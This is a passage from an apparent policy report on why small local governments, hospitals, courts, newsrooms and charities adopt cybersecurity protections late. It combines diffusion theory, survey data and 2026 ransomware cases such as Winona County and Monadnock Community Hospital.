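### Knowing enough to use a warning

Organisations that have not yet adopted a protective measure differ in their ability to do so, which the Bass model does not account for. Cohen and Levinthal (1990) explain this difference in *Absorptive Capacity*. Absorptive capacity is an organisation's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, take it in and use it, and it depends largely on what the organisation already knows. One study they cite found that students who had learned the programming language Pascal learned LISP, another language, much more effectively than beginners did. Similarly, an administrator who has never managed user accounts will get little from an alert about stolen login sessions.

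The theory predicts that institutions without security knowledge will lag and find it hard to catch up. An organisation that stops learning about a fast-moving field may lack the absorptive capacity to notice signs that the field has become important, so it sees no reason to invest in more. If it does notice, catching up takes more investment than it would have earlier. Cohen and Levinthal call this "lockout".

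Knowledge also has to reach the right part of the organisation. One well-informed person isn't enough if colleagues can't understand what that person passes on or if nobody knows who could use it. Warren County's engineer received Peckham's letter, but he did not pay the bills. Somebody needed to know that the letter concerned the treasurer's office, and knowing that takes no technical expertise.

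Cohen and Levinthal think hiring consultants has limited effect when the new knowledge has to fit in with an organisation's other activities, because outsiders do not know its routines. They were writing about companies developing products, so the argument applies better to some security measures than to others. A contractor can set up multi-factor authentication for a clinic's standard email service without knowing much about the clinic, but would find it harder to work out which old laboratory machine will stop working after an update.

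### More warnings, wider gaps

The knowledge-gap hypothesis, proposed in *Mass Media Flow and Differential Growth in Knowledge* (Tichenor, Donohue and Olien, 1970), holds that as the media carry more information on a subject, people of higher social status learn it faster than others, so the gap in knowledge tends to grow even if everyone learns something. Educated people learn more because they read more easily, already know more and have more people to discuss the subject with. They are also more likely to seek out and remember such news, and newspapers cater to their interests.

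Opinion polls fitted the hypothesis. Between 1949 and 1965, the share of Americans who expected people to reach the moon rose from under 20% to over 80% among the college-educated, but reached 38% among those with a grade-school education. Tichenor and colleagues also compared a town whose newspapers had been on strike for a week with a nearby town that still had its paper. On an 11-question test of current events, college-educated residents outscored those with a high-school education by 0.44 points in the strike town and 1.08 points in the other. They treat this result as tentative because the towns differed in other ways and nobody had tested the residents before the strike.

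Applied to institutions, the knowledge gap hypothesis predicts that extra security bulletins will mostly benefit those that already have someone to read them. This extends the hypothesis beyond its evidence, which concerns individuals. Tichenor and colleagues also limited it to public affairs and science news of general interest, and said it need not hold for specialised topics such as lawn care. A short notice for town treasurers might benefit towns more evenly if it reaches the treasurers directly and tells them exactly what to do.

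### Pressure to conform

Some organisations adopt a practice because others expect it of them, whether or not they have studied its merits. In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell describe three pressures that make organisations in the same field alike. Coercive pressure comes from laws and from the funders an organisation depends on. Imitative pressure leads an organisation unsure what to do to copy one that seems successful. Professional pressure comes through shared training and associations, which teach people in the same occupation what counts as good practice.

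On this account, an institution would be slow to adopt protective measures if nobody can require it to act, it has no comparable institution to copy, and it employs no security professional. A small newsroom may meet all three conditions. A rural hospital has regulators but may not have a security officer who goes to conferences.

Rogers finds that innovations generally spread fastest when a few people in authority decide for everyone, but those who must carry out the decision may get round it. In 1974 the United States required new cars to have a device that kept the engine from starting until the people in front had fastened their seat belts. The public objected so strongly that Congress reversed the law after about a year. An institution under pressure may also appear to adopt a measure without really doing so, much as Nather described organisations concentrating on satisfying their auditors.

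The theories are hard to tell apart because they mostly predict that the same institutions will adopt protections late. A remote clinic with no IT staff has few contacts, little security knowledge and no professionals on its payroll, so its late adoption would fit all of them. Comparing a wealthy but isolated hospital with a poor county whose treasurer belongs to an active professional association would be more informative. If the county adopts first, contacts probably matter more than money.

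### Where better warnings stop helping

The steps from warning to defence form a chain, and multiplying the share of institutions that get through each one gives the share that adopt. Suppose that 80% hear of a threat, 60% of those believe that it applies to them, 50% of the believers are able to respond, and 70% of those who are able act:

0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.168

About 17% of institutions put the measure into use, although most have heard the warning. If the warning reached every institution, that share would rise only to 21%. If the warning reached no more institutions than it does now, but the share able to respond rose from 50% to 90%, 30% would use the measure.

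The figures are invented, but the calculation shows why a successful publicity campaign can have disappointing results. Improving a step multiplies the final result by the ratio of that step's new success rate to its old one, so the steps where most institutions fail offer the most room for gain. If a campaign already reaches 80% of institutions, extending its reach can raise the result by at most a quarter.

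The gain from wider reach may be even smaller, because the institutions a campaign misses are probably less able to respond than those it reaches, if the knowledge-gap hypothesis holds for them. If only 25% of the institutions that would believe the warning but don't receive it could respond, instead of 50%, reaching every institution would raise adoption to about 19%. But another email costs far less than more staff, so a small gain from publicity might still be good value.

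The calculation assumes that institutions keep the measure once they adopt it. If a fifth of adopters let it lapse, the 17% falls to about 13%. The calculation also assumes that institutions choose for themselves, but they don't when a provider turns a protection on for all its customers.

### Is it rational to be late?

A late adopter may have weighed a measure and sensibly decided against it, rather than lacked the contacts, knowledge or means to adopt it. Rogers accepts that this happens. Closer study of some late adopters showed that the innovation suited them less well, perhaps because they had smaller operations and fewer resources, so they may have been "extremely rational" in not adopting.

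A hypothetical clinic faces a 2% chance each year of an attack that would cost it $100,000 and cost its patients and others $400,000. A measure that takes $3,000 of staff time a year would halve that chance. The measure would save the clinic an expected $1,000 a year (1% of $100,000), so a clinic considering only its own budget would rationally decline it. The measure is still worth adopting for the public, because the total expected saving is $5,000 a year, most of it to patients and others.

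Competing duties strengthen the case for waiting, because the $3,000 might otherwise pay for nursing hours whose benefit is certain and immediate. This trade-off may well be the main reason institutions delay costly measures, such as replacing old equipment. More warnings would do little for these institutions, but a subsidy, a legal requirement or a cheaper product would change the trade-off.

The argument is weaker for the call-back check, which takes a few minutes. Warren County's insurance covered only a small part of the money at stake, so the county would have borne most of the loss. In that case, no plausible competing duty was important enough to justify skipping a phone call. An office could reasonably skip the call only if it thought fraud was extremely unlikely.

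An institution that delayed may well have believed its risk was low, and defenders of the rational view could call the delay reasonable given that belief. But almost any delay looks rational if one assumes a low enough perceived risk, so the belief has to be checked against the facts. Past years without an attack are becoming a less reliable guide to risk as AI makes small targets worth attacking. Lockout explains why an institution might not notice this change. Its decision to delay could be sensible given the information it has and still be a mistake, in which case a convincing warning would help.

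### The objection to "laggard"

The word "laggard" implies that whoever adopts last is at fault. Rogers calls this individual-blame bias and criticises his own field for it. Researchers often accepted their sponsoring agencies' view and surveyed people who had not adopted an innovation rather than the organisations promoting it. The stereotype can also be self-fulfilling, because advisers who think late adopters are stubborn stop visiting them, and without advice they are even less likely to adopt.

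Sometimes an innovation spreads unevenly because it is unsuited to small adopters. Large Californian farms quickly adopted mechanical tomato pickers, but small growers could not afford the machines, and thousands of them had to give up growing tomatoes. A security product that needs a full-time specialist would put small institutions in a similar position, and a clinic with no specialist could not fairly be called a laggard for not buying it.

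The objection is a persuasive criticism of the word, which Rogers still used in the 2003 edition, but it does not show that delay always has causes outside the institution. Rogers separates cause, which evidence can establish, from blame, which depends on values, and he accepts that it is sometimes right to study the adopter's characteristics. He recommends involving potential adopters in defining the problem. A security agency that did so might learn that a clinic's nurses share one computer and cannot use their phones on the ward. That would be a reason to offer a different kind of login before sending another reminder.

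## What surveys show about who is behind

If the theories are right, small and poor organisations should adopt protective measures later than large and rich ones. A large random survey in Britain supports this for businesses and charities. The evidence on American local governments is mostly opinion and self-assessment, and the big surveys have no separate figures for courts or newsrooms.

### State officials' opinion of local governments

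The National Association of State Chief Information Officers (NASCIO) and the consulting firm Deloitte survey the security chiefs of US state governments every two years. For the *2026 NASCIO-Deloitte Cybersecurity Study*, the chiefs of all 50 states, the District of Columbia and the US Virgin Islands answered a questionnaire that opened in late October 2025. Only 22% were very or extremely confident that their own state's information was safe from cyberthreats, down from 48% in 2022. They had even less confidence in local governments and public higher education, with 63% not very confident or not confident at all, up from 35%.

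Some accounts misreport these figures. Even the press release, Deloitte's *State CISOs Report Lower Confidence Across the Public Sector Cyber Ecosystem* (2026), gives 26% where the study gives 22%. In the study, 26% is the share of state chief information security officers who were at least somewhat confident in local governments and higher education, down from 59% in 2022.

The chiefs' opinion of local bodies worsened much more than their opinion of their own state's protection, in which the share who were not very confident rose only from 13% to 20%. General pessimism doesn't explain that difference, though the chiefs had reasons to be more pessimistic. NASCIO and Deloitte report that 16% had suffered budget cuts, compared with none in 2024, and that the share who thought their staff had the necessary skills fell from 47% to 22%.

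These answers are opinions, and the chiefs who gave them may not know local governments well. About 77% of them oversee security for their state's executive branch, and only another 10% have a wider remit. The group is also small, so 22% is about eleven people. Still, every state took part, so the results do not depend on which states replied.

The share of chiefs who saw AI-enabled attacks as a threat for the coming year fell from 71% in 2024 to 55%, while concern about phishing barely changed (65% to 67%) and concern about breaches at suppliers and contractors rose from 73% to 78%. The chiefs may have come to see AI as part of phishing and other familiar threats, or they may have decided that their fears in 2024 were exaggerated. One of them still wrote that the speed of attacks was "accelerating at a blistering pace". The survey also opened before the surge in recorded flaws in 2026, so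 it is a poor guide to what they think now.

### British businesses and charities

Asking organisations what protection they have is more informative than asking an official outside them. For the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), Ipsos questioned random samples of 2,112 businesses and 1,085 registered charities between August and December 2025. A micro business has one to nine employees, a medium one 50 to 249, and a large one 250 or more.

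| In the past year, or at the time of the survey | Micro businesses | Medium businesses | Large businesses | All charities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required multi-factor authentication | 43% | 79% | 90% | 38% |
| Trained staff in security | 14% | 54% | 84% | 17% |
| Had a formal plan for responding to incidents | 21% | 57% | 76% | 19% |
| Looked for outside information or guidance | 41% | 71% | 61% | 31% |
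| Had heard of Cyber Essentials, a government-backed security scheme | 14% | 56% | 64% | 16% |
| Noticed a breach or attack | 42% | 65% | 69% | 28% |

The margins of error are about 3 percentage points for micro businesses and up to 8.5 for large ones, much smaller than the gaps between the two groups. Large businesses look for outside guidance less often than medium ones, probably because more of them employ their own specialists.

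Charities differ by income in much the same way. Of those with an annual income below £100,000, 13% had trained staff, compared with 49% of those with £500,000 or more. The figures for outside guidance were 21% and 72%.

The poorest charities also did less than a year earlier, when 18% of them had trained staff and 32% had looked for guidance. The share whose leaders treated security as a high priority fell from 64% to 53%, while among high-income charities it held steady at 87%. But the share of micro businesses requiring multi-factor authentication rose from 35% to 43%.

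Small businesses, with 10 to 49 employees, lost the previous year's gains. The share with a formal security policy fell from 59% to 52%, and the share that had assessed their security risks fell from 48% to 41%. Ipsos draws a new sample each year, so the figures cannot show whether any particular business dropped a security measure.

### Hearing the advice and acting on it

Cyber Essentials certifies that an organisation has basic controls in five areas: firewalls, secure settings, user access, protection against malicious software, and updates. 17% of businesses had heard of the scheme, but 24% reported controls in all five areas. Three times as many micro businesses required multi-factor authentication as had heard of the scheme. Awareness of official guidance is therefore a poor measure of how well protected an organisation is.

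Suppliers probably account for much of the difference. About 44% of micro businesses had an outside security provider, and some of those providers presumably set up protection for clients who had never read any guidance. Only 1% of businesses named the British government's National Cyber Security Centre when asked where they got advice.

Even guidance written for small organisations reaches larger ones more easily. Of high-income charities, 29% had heard of the agency's Small Charity Guide, compared with only 17% of charities overall. The knowledge-gap hypothesis would predict this difference, although larger charities also have more staff who might have come across the guide.

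When interviewers read out a list of government schemes and guidance, 58% of businesses recognised at least one, up from 38% a year earlier. Some of that rise may come from the list itself, which had two new entries. Of the businesses that recognised something, 38% had changed their security as a result. Multiplying the two gives the share of all businesses that heard official advice and acted on it:

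0.58 × 0.38 = 0.22

For charities the result is 21%. Of the businesses that recognised some guidance, 46% had done nothing in response, up from 39% the year before. Some may already have had the recommended measures in place. But the share doing nothing grew as recognition spread, which suggests that reaching more people is not enough. Size mattered here too, since 49% of medium businesses that knew of guidance had made a change, compared with 36% of micro businesses.

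The survey covers AI in much less detail. About 31% of businesses and 25% of charities were using AI, adopting it or actively considering it. Within that group, 24% of businesses and 27% of charities had security practices for managing the risks, or about 7% of all businesses and 7% of all charities. The main results do not break these figures down by organisation size. The practices also concern an organisation's own use of AI, such as staff pasting personal data into a chatbot, rather than its defences against criminals who use AI. In follow-up interviews, most organisations said they did not know of any AI-enabled attack on them, though they assumed that some phishing emails used AI.

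### Leaders rating their own organisations

The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026) is the best-known source of international comparisons between sectors. Respondents judged whether their organisation's cyber resilience, meaning its ability to limit the damage from an incident, met minimum requirements. They rated it insufficient at 37% of NGOs, 23% of public-sector organisations and 11% of private companies. Organisations with small revenues were twice as likely as those with large revenues to rate their resilience insufficient, and more of them reported a shortage of security skills (46% compared with 29%).

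The order is plausible, but the percentages don't describe NGOs or public bodies in general. The World Economic Forum surveyed 804 qualified people from 92 countries between 25 August and 1 October 2025, and 544 of them were chief executives, security chiefs or other top executives. Few NGOs have a security chief. The Forum's comparison by headcount also classes employers with up to 1,000 employees as small, which would include many businesses classed as large in Britain.

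Such a sample affects the answers about AI. In the Forum's survey, 64% of organisations had a process for assessing the security of AI tools. The nearest British figure is 24%, the share of businesses with some interest in AI that had practices for managing its risks. The questions differ, but probably not enough to explain a 40-point gap.

The World Economic Forum reports that the share of respondents assessing their AI tools was 37% and rose over the next year. Some of the increase may reflect a different mix of people answering, because its *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2025* (2025) had only 321 qualified respondents.

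### Local governments that score themselves

The Center for Internet Security's *Nationwide Cybersecurity Review* (2025) is a survey mainly of American local governments. Participants rate their security programmes from 1 to 7, with 5 the recommended score. In the round from October 2024 to February 2025, 4,151 organisations participated, of which 3,538 (85%) were local. The United States has about 90,000 local governments, including school districts and other special districts, so at most around 4% of them took part.

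The institutions that take part in these surveys are unlikely to be typical, because a county with nobody responsible for security has no one to fill in a long questionnaire about it. Participation also depends on how hard each state pushes for it. In testimony to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), Tennessee said it led the country in completed reviews in both 2024 and 2025, after an outreach effort that also made more than 680 organisations eligible for security grants.

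When more organisations join a survey, the average score can fall even if every earlier participant has improved. The Center for Internet Security's *2022 Nationwide Cybersecurity Review Summary Report* (2023) covered 3,681 organisations, 470 fewer than the 2024 round. Suppose, with invented scores, that those 3,681 averaged 5.0 and all improved to 5.1, while 470 newcomers joined with an average of 3.5. The overall average would fall to 4.92, although the review had become more representative.

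### Fewer attacks, or fewer noticed?

In the British survey, 42% of micro businesses reported a breach or attack in the past year, compared with 69% of large ones. Taken at face value, the businesses with the weakest defences have the least trouble. But people can report only what they have noticed, so

observed rate = true rate × share detected

In the survey, 42% of micro businesses and 69% of large businesses reported attacks. Both groups could still face equal risk if an affected micro business is about 61% as likely to notice an attack as a large one (42 ÷ 69). For example, the survey would show these figures if attacks affected 70% of each group, and 60% of the affected micro businesses and almost all of the affected large ones noticed. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology itself suggests that smaller organisations may be worse at identifying and reporting attacks because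 their monitoring is less sophisticated.

The simplest explanation is that small organisations suffer fewer attacks, and there are good reasons to believe it. They have fewer inboxes to receive phishing emails and less money to steal. A business also counts as affected if it notices just one attack all year. If it receives twenty attacks and has only a 10% chance of noticing each, its chance of noticing at least one is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. For 40% of attacked micro businesses to notice nothing, many of them would have to receive very few attacks or have almost no chance of noticing each one.

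Ransomware offers another check, because criminals have to reveal themselves to demand a ransom. About 7% of large businesses reported ransomware attacks, compared with 1% of businesses overall. These figures include attempts that security software blocked, which a business without monitoring might never notice. The survey's separate count of cyber crimes, which is meant to exclude blocked attacks, still shows a gap. Crimes other than phishing affected 6% of large businesses and 3% of all businesses. The sample included only 155 large businesses, so 6% is about nine of them, and the size of this gap is uncertain.

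Both explanations are probably partly right, and the survey cannot separate them. Decoy systems like VulnCheck's come closer to measuring the true rate of attacks because they record attacks whether or not anyone is watching, but they do not show how often attackers choose a real clinic over a real bank.

Figures on protective measures are more useful than figures on attacks for deciding who is behind, because a business owner who fails to notice attacks can still say whether the business requires multi-factor authentication. Answers about protective measures can also be inaccurate. Organisations may want to look good, and only 3% of respondents in micro businesses worked specifically in IT, so some were probably guessing about their firewalls. If small organisations overstate their defences more than large ones do, the true gap is wider than the survey shows.

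### The fall in ransomware attacks

Surveys in Britain had not found more organisations reporting attacks by the end of 2025, although an increase would be expected if AI makes attacks cheaper. The share of businesses reporting a ransomware attack was 3% in each of the two previous surveys and 1% in the latest. The share suffering any cyber crime went from 22% to 20% to 19%, a change too small to be statistically significant.

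Poor detection doesn't easily explain the fall in ransomware. Businesses would have had to become much worse at noticing it within a year, yet the share with up-to-date malware protection rose from 77% to 81% over the same period. The fall is evidence against the simple view that AI steadily increases the harm to everyone.

The survey is weaker evidence about how much damage ransomware does. The fall was in attacks of all kinds, including failed ones. The share of businesses that experienced ransomware crimes, which the survey counts only if somebody demanded a ransom, stayed at 1%, while the share of charities rose from under 0.5% to 1%. These percentages rest on a few dozen organisations at most. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology says in its technical report that organisations with serious incidents may be less willing to take part, though it has no direct evidence of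 this. The survey also misses businesses that closed after an attack.

Harm can also grow while the number of victims falls. Among businesses that noticed a breach or attack, the share that recovered from the worst one within a day fell from 92% to 87%, and the share that lost revenue or share value rose from 2% to 5%. Fraud losses, which the FBI tallies from victims' complaints, can likewise rise even if the share of organisations affected does not.

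The median business put the cost of its most disruptive incident at £0, and only the top 5% put it at £4,000 or more. An owner who has dealt with several harmless phishing emails may reasonably conclude that attacks are a nuisance, even though those emails are little guide to the rare attack that closes an organisation for weeks. That conclusion would help to explain why so much guidance produces no action.

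### The five kinds of institution

The British survey excludes public bodies other than schools, colleges and universities, so it has no results for councils, public hospitals or courts. It does include 101 private health and social care businesses, of which 33% noticed a breach or attack, but this group mixes clinics with care providers. Newspaper publishers are grouped with software companies in the information and communication sector, so that sector's high rate of 63% is almost no help in estimating the rate for a four-person newsroom. Surveys of judges and journalists cover fabricated material rather than the security of their institutions.

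The table has gaps where these cross-sector surveys lack data. Single-sector studies may fill some of them, but unless those studies use the same questions and sampling, they cannot show whether courts are further behind than charities.

| Institution | What the surveys measured | Who measured it | What has no comparable figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local government | Self-scored security programmes; state officials' confidence | Center for Internet Security; NASCIO and Deloitte | Protective measures and attacks in a random sample |
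| Hospital | Measures and attacks at private British health and care businesses | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Public hospitals; small hospitals against large ones |
| Court | Nothing separately; the public sector as a whole rated its resilience | World Economic Forum | Awareness, measures and attacks |
| Small newsroom | Nothing separately; British publishers fall in a sector with software companies | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Awareness, measures and attacks |
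| NGO | Awareness, measures and attacks at British charities, partly by income; self-rated resilience worldwide | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology; World Economic Forum | Measures and attacks in a random sample outside Britain |

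## Ransomware in local governments and hospitals

Hospitals and local governments have had ten years of warning about ransomware. In 2016 an attack shut Hollywood Presbyterian, a Los Angeles hospital, for ten days, and the hospital paid $17,000. *Cybersecurity as it relates to perfusion*, a paper on the security of heart-lung equipment, describes this as the first ransomware attack on a hospital to get wide publicity. In 2017 WannaCry hit 50 British hospitals, which cancelled almost 20,000 appointments. The FBI counted 460 ransomware attacks on American health care in 2025, more than on any other critical sector, according to Think Global Health's *Cyberattacks Hit U.S. Health Care Hardest*. Few of these victims can have been unaware of ransomware, so most of the failures must come after an institution hears of the threat, when it has to set up a defence and maintain it.

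### From the first intrusion to the last repair

Curry County, on the Oregon coast, lost its computer systems to ransomware in 2023. "Everything was compromised, everything was gone," former commissioner Brad Alcorn recalled in December 2026, when state legislators reviewed the attack. Whole Community News' *2023 Curry County cyberattack* (2026) reports that the intruders had been watching from inside the system for 60 days.

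An intruder usually gets in with a stolen password, through an unpatched flaw, or through a supplier that has access. Multi-factor authentication and prompt patching would stop many of these attempts. But many state and local agencies run systems too old to support multi-factor authentication or modern security software, according to *Improving State and Local Government Cybersecurity*, from the Washington think tank ITIF. Training staff to spot phishing helps against only some attacks. In August 2026 an attack took down the whole network of Washburn County, Wisconsin. It did not start with an employee clicking on anything, county board chair Lolita Olson says in Martinez's *After Cyberattack, Rural Washburn County Upping Security* (2026).

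Once inside, the intruder looks for accounts that control other machines, copies valuable files and finds the backups. Intruders often do this with the administrators' own tools, which traditional antivirus software does not flag. Dividing the network limits how far one stolen account can reach, but somebody has to redesign the network and maintain the divisions. Monitoring can reveal the intruder if somebody responds to the alerts.

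Small institutions can rarely staff that monitoring themselves. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on watch at all times takes more than four full-time employees, even before holidays and sick leave. Many local bodies spend less than $100,000 a year on security, according to an MS-ISAC report described in Help Net Security's *Local governments struggle to defend critical infrastructure as threats grow*. Their only options are to buy monitoring from outside or share it. Monitoring only during office hours leaves nights and weekends uncovered. An attack on Chelan County, Washington, came on the Sunday of a holiday weekend in May 2026, and a New Hampshire hospital detected its network problems on a Sunday afternoon that November.

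Curry County had two months to notice the intruders, but other institutions may have far less time. Tennessee's chief information officer told Congress that attackers can now move between systems in minutes or seconds (Darby, 2026). She gave no figures on how often this happens, but if staff don't see an alert until morning, they will be too late to stop an attack that fast.

Victims usually notice the attack when files stop opening and a ransom demand appears. They can limit the damage at this stage if they have backups that the intruder can't reach and staff who are allowed to disconnect everything at once. Washburn County had both, and its staff unplugged the systems after finding the attack early in the morning. Olson says that all the backups were good. Iowa County, Wisconsin, fared worse in 2025, when the attacker deliberately deleted a large part of the county's network.

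A small institution may lack safe backups because it is easiest to keep copies on the same network as the originals. It may also have no plan for who can shut down the network at five in the morning. Darby says several local bodies entered Tennessee's support programme without any formal way to respond to an incident.

John Israel, Minnesota's chief information officer, explains in Work's *Winona County paid $128K ransom after cyberattack; then was attacked again* (2026) that as more organisations learned to restore their files from backups, attackers began stealing the data first and threatening to publish it. The main protections against this are to hold less sensitive data and to notice large transfers out of the network, but the law requires counties to keep most of their records.

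Recovery takes longest because staff must find out how the intruder got in, wipe and rebuild machines, restore data in a sensible order and notify people whose records the criminals took. A rehearsal would show whether the backups work and how long restoring them takes, but it needs spare equipment and several days of staff time, and a county with one IT employee has trouble finding either. Specialist help is expensive. After a security threat in October 2026, the council of Jefferson County, Missouri, approved up to $500,000 for forensic analysis and legal services, as Stetina reports in *County investigates cybersecurity threat*.

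### Four attacks on three counties

Criminals carried out two cyberattacks on Winona County, Minnesota, in 2026. After the first, on 22 January, the county paid a ransom of $128,539 to restore its services and protect residents' personal information. Insurance covered about $50,000, and local taxes paid the rest. As far as the authorities can tell, different criminals carried out the second attack, 75 days later. Emergency services kept running both times, but some staff went back to pen and paper. After the second attack, the governor sent the National Guard's cybersecurity unit to help.

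The table compares Winona's attacks with those on Washburn and Chelan. The Chelan details come from GovTech's *After Cyber Attack, Chelan County, Wash., Recovers Server* (2026) and from a local radio station's update, KW3's *What's Still Down After the Chelan County Malware Attack?*

| Attack in 2026 | What officials called it | Disruption | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winona County, 22 January | Ransomware | Some operations paused | $196,740, plus the $128,539 ransom |
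| Winona County, 7 April | Ransomware | Critical systems disrupted for at least a week | Close to $300,000 |
| Chelan County, 24 May | Malware | Financial server back after 12 days; court closures continuing after 24 | No figure available |
| Washburn County, 6 August | Cyberattack | Whole network down; affected systems rebuilt by a September meeting | At least $59,898 |

Washburn has about 16,000 residents, and people in a place that small might expect criminals to overlook it. It was attacked during a summer in which about a dozen states reported attacks on water and wastewater utilities, but Olson saw no sign of a connection and attributed Washburn's selection to "luck of the draw".

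Washburn's backups and quick disconnection probably helped keep its bill low, but the counties also differ in size, and the intruders may not have got as far in Washburn. Neither measure stopped them from stealing data, including some people's personal information.

A victim that pays a ransom still has to investigate, rebuild and notify people, so comparing ransom demands with recovery costs makes paying look cheaper than it is. Among larger cities, ITIF reports that Atlanta refused a demand for $55,000 in 2018 and spent around $17 million on recovery, while Baltimore refused $76,000 and spent between $10 million and $18 million. Winona paid after the January attack, and its response cost $196,740 on top of the ransom. Paying also doesn't fix the weakness that let the criminals in, and the county has only their word that they deleted the stolen data. Nobody has shown that Winona's payment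 attracted its second attacker.

### Why counties fix known weaknesses late

Annual budgets suit security poorly because a county that learns of a weakness in February may have to wait until the next budget year for money to fix it. Most local bodies can't borrow or make large emergency investments, according to the MS-ISAC report. The most useful protections are often annual subscriptions, which a one-off grant can fund only temporarily. Short-term grants also make it hard to hire permanent staff.

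Money becomes easier to find after an attack. Jefferson County's council approved its half a million dollars unanimously in a single vote. In December 2026 Minnesota's governor authorised disaster aid covering 75% of Winona County's eligible costs from both attacks, as MPR News' *Gov. Walz authorizes state disaster aid for Winona County cyberattacks* (2026) reports. The aid does not cover the ransom. The two attacks cost about $615,000 including the ransom. If insurance paid only its share of the ransom, the county itself bears roughly $200,000, or a third.

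This arrangement weakens the financial case for prevention, because the county pays the full cost of a new defence but only part of the cost of an attack. Few county boards probably reasoned this way deliberately, since the aid was not guaranteed and came more than ten months after the first attack. Still, paying 75% of a monitoring subscription might have cost the state less than paying 75% of the recovery.

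Staffing is a more basic obstacle. Darby describes local governments that relied on part-time or shared staff to run systems supporting emergency services. Those employees also fix printers and set up laptops, and residents complain about these things sooner than about a missing patch.

Old systems persist for similar reasons. A county has no reason to replace a program that prints tax bills correctly until the maker stops fixing its flaws. By then, replacing it means converting decades of records and retraining staff to use a program that does roughly what the old one did.

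Elected boards make these decisions, usually without a security specialist among their members. According to Governing's *What Do Ransomware Attacks Truly Cost?* (2026), state and local governments are more likely to face ransomware than almost any other major emergency. But voters notice a repaired bridge more than a tested backup, an example of Rogers's point about observability in politics. After the attack on Washburn, Olson said people never expect to become victims but should prepare because they will.

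A county cannot control some weaknesses in its suppliers' systems. In 2023 criminals used one flaw in MOVEit, a file-transfer program, to expose data from more than 2,700 organisations, including state health and education departments. Patching a county's own systems would not have protected records that a contractor kept in such a program. A shared supplier can also protect many customers with one repair, but small customers have little power to demand it.

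Israel says that governments have to be right all the time while criminals have to be right only once. This is true of keeping intruders out, but governments' position is less hopeless than it suggests. An intruder who gets in still has to avoid detection, reach the backups and cause enough disruption to make the victim pay. Washburn failed to keep its attackers out but recovered from its own backups.

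### Courts on someone else's network

Attacks on local governments often disrupt the courts that use their networks. The attack on Atlanta paralysed court systems along with utility billing, and one on Dallas in 2023 disrupted courts, police and the fire service. Chelan County's court closures continued for more than three weeks after the malware attack. A judge in such a place may have no say over the county's backups, and the county IT office may reasonably restore emergency dispatch and payroll before the court calendar.

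A court system with its own network avoids this dependence but can fail as a whole. In October 2023 an attack on the Kansas judicial branch took electronic filing and case records offline across the state, and courts worked on paper for weeks. Centralising gives a small courthouse better technology than it could afford alone, but also exposes it to every failure of the shared system. Johnson County's district court stayed online because it used a separate system, but Johnson is a populous suburban county that could afford one.

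### What makes hospitals different

Monadnock Community Hospital serves the area around Peterborough, in southern New Hampshire. It first detected network problems on 8 November 2026, according to *A 'cyber incident' is disrupting services at Monadnock Community Hospital* (2026) from NHPR, the state's public radio network. The phones were down by the next day and ambulances were going elsewhere. In McLaughlin's *Monadnock Community Hospital confirms cyber incident* (2026), the hospital says that outpatient laboratory and radiology appointments and some major elective surgery had also stopped. Minor procedures continued, and the emergency department treated people who came without an ambulance.

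Monadnock Community Hospital's phones worked again about a week after what it calls a "cyber incident", which it has not confirmed was ransomware. The hospital missed its 30 November target for restoring cancelled services, and on 2 December, in the fourth week of disruption, it had no new date, according to McLaughlin's *Monadnock Community Hospital continues fight to restore systems* (2026). Federal law enforcement is investigating.

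A county clerk's office can install updates at the weekend, but a hospital never closes, so it has no good time to restart all its systems. The need to keep treating patients also gives criminals leverage. Attackers demanded $1.5 million from one clinic, which negotiated them down to $435,000 over a weekend because, as its negotiator told NHPR (2023), people could not go without health care. The clinic was running again by the end of Monday.

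Medical devices are also hard to secure. A scanner or an infusion pump contains a computer, often with an old operating system, and the hospital usually can't update it without the maker's approval. The maker has to check that the update doesn't change how the device treats patients, and may no longer support older models. Replacing a working scanner because its software is old costs far more than replacing an office computer. Hospitals can instead isolate these devices from the rest of the network, but this requires staff who know both the devices and the network.

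Many hospitals also have little money to spare, which makes it hard to pay for a second set of backups. Weeks before Monadnock's trouble, the neighbouring Cheshire Medical Center announced it would close an inpatient rehabilitation unit because of budget losses (*Cheshire Medical Center to close Farnum rehab unit*, Monadnock Ledger-Transcript, 2026).

Attacks disrupt large hospitals too, so poverty isn't the only reason hospitals are vulnerable. In October 2026 the University of New Mexico's health system, which runs the state's only Level 1 trauma centre, cancelled clinic appointments and diverted ambulances, according to EMS1's *Cyberattack forces N.M.'s only Level 1 trauma center to divert ambulances* (2026). That same month a small hospital in Falls City, Nebraska, sent critical patients elsewhere and switched to paper while it replaced its computers and network, according to DysruptionHub's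 *Cyberattack diverts critical patients from Community Medical Center in Nebraska* (2026). Larger hospitals have more staff to help with recovery, but they also have more systems to restore.

### Do patients die?

The best evidence comes from Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay (2026), in *Hacked to Pieces?* They built a database of ransomware attacks on hospitals and linked it to claims from Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. They tracked changes at each attacked hospital, starting the week before the attack.

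The change alone would prove little, since deaths also rise and fall with the season. Neprash and colleagues therefore compared attacked hospitals with hospitals that were attacked at least five weeks later and had not yet been disrupted. The two groups resemble each other in whatever makes a hospital a target, while hospitals that were never attacked might differ in many other ways.

The researchers measured deaths among patients who were already in hospital when the attack began. Ambulances take many of the sickest patients elsewhere during an attack, so including new arrivals could make the attacked hospital look safer than it is.

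According to the abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026), patient volume fell by 17–24% in the first week of an attack and recovered within three weeks. Among patients already admitted, deaths in hospital rose by 34–38% in relative terms. SecureWorld (2024), writing about an earlier version of the study, reports that about three in 100 hospitalised Medicare patients normally die, compared with four in 100 during an attack. The researchers estimated then that ransomware killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021.

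The design makes it hard to attribute the result to sicker patients arriving, and the rise is too large to dismiss. But the estimate covers only Medicare patients and leaves out anyone who died after an ambulance took them further away. If an attack delays discharges, some people may also die in hospital who would otherwise have died at home or in a nursing home. The total is small partly because few patients are in an attacked hospital at any one time, so it does not mean that an attack poses little danger to those patients.

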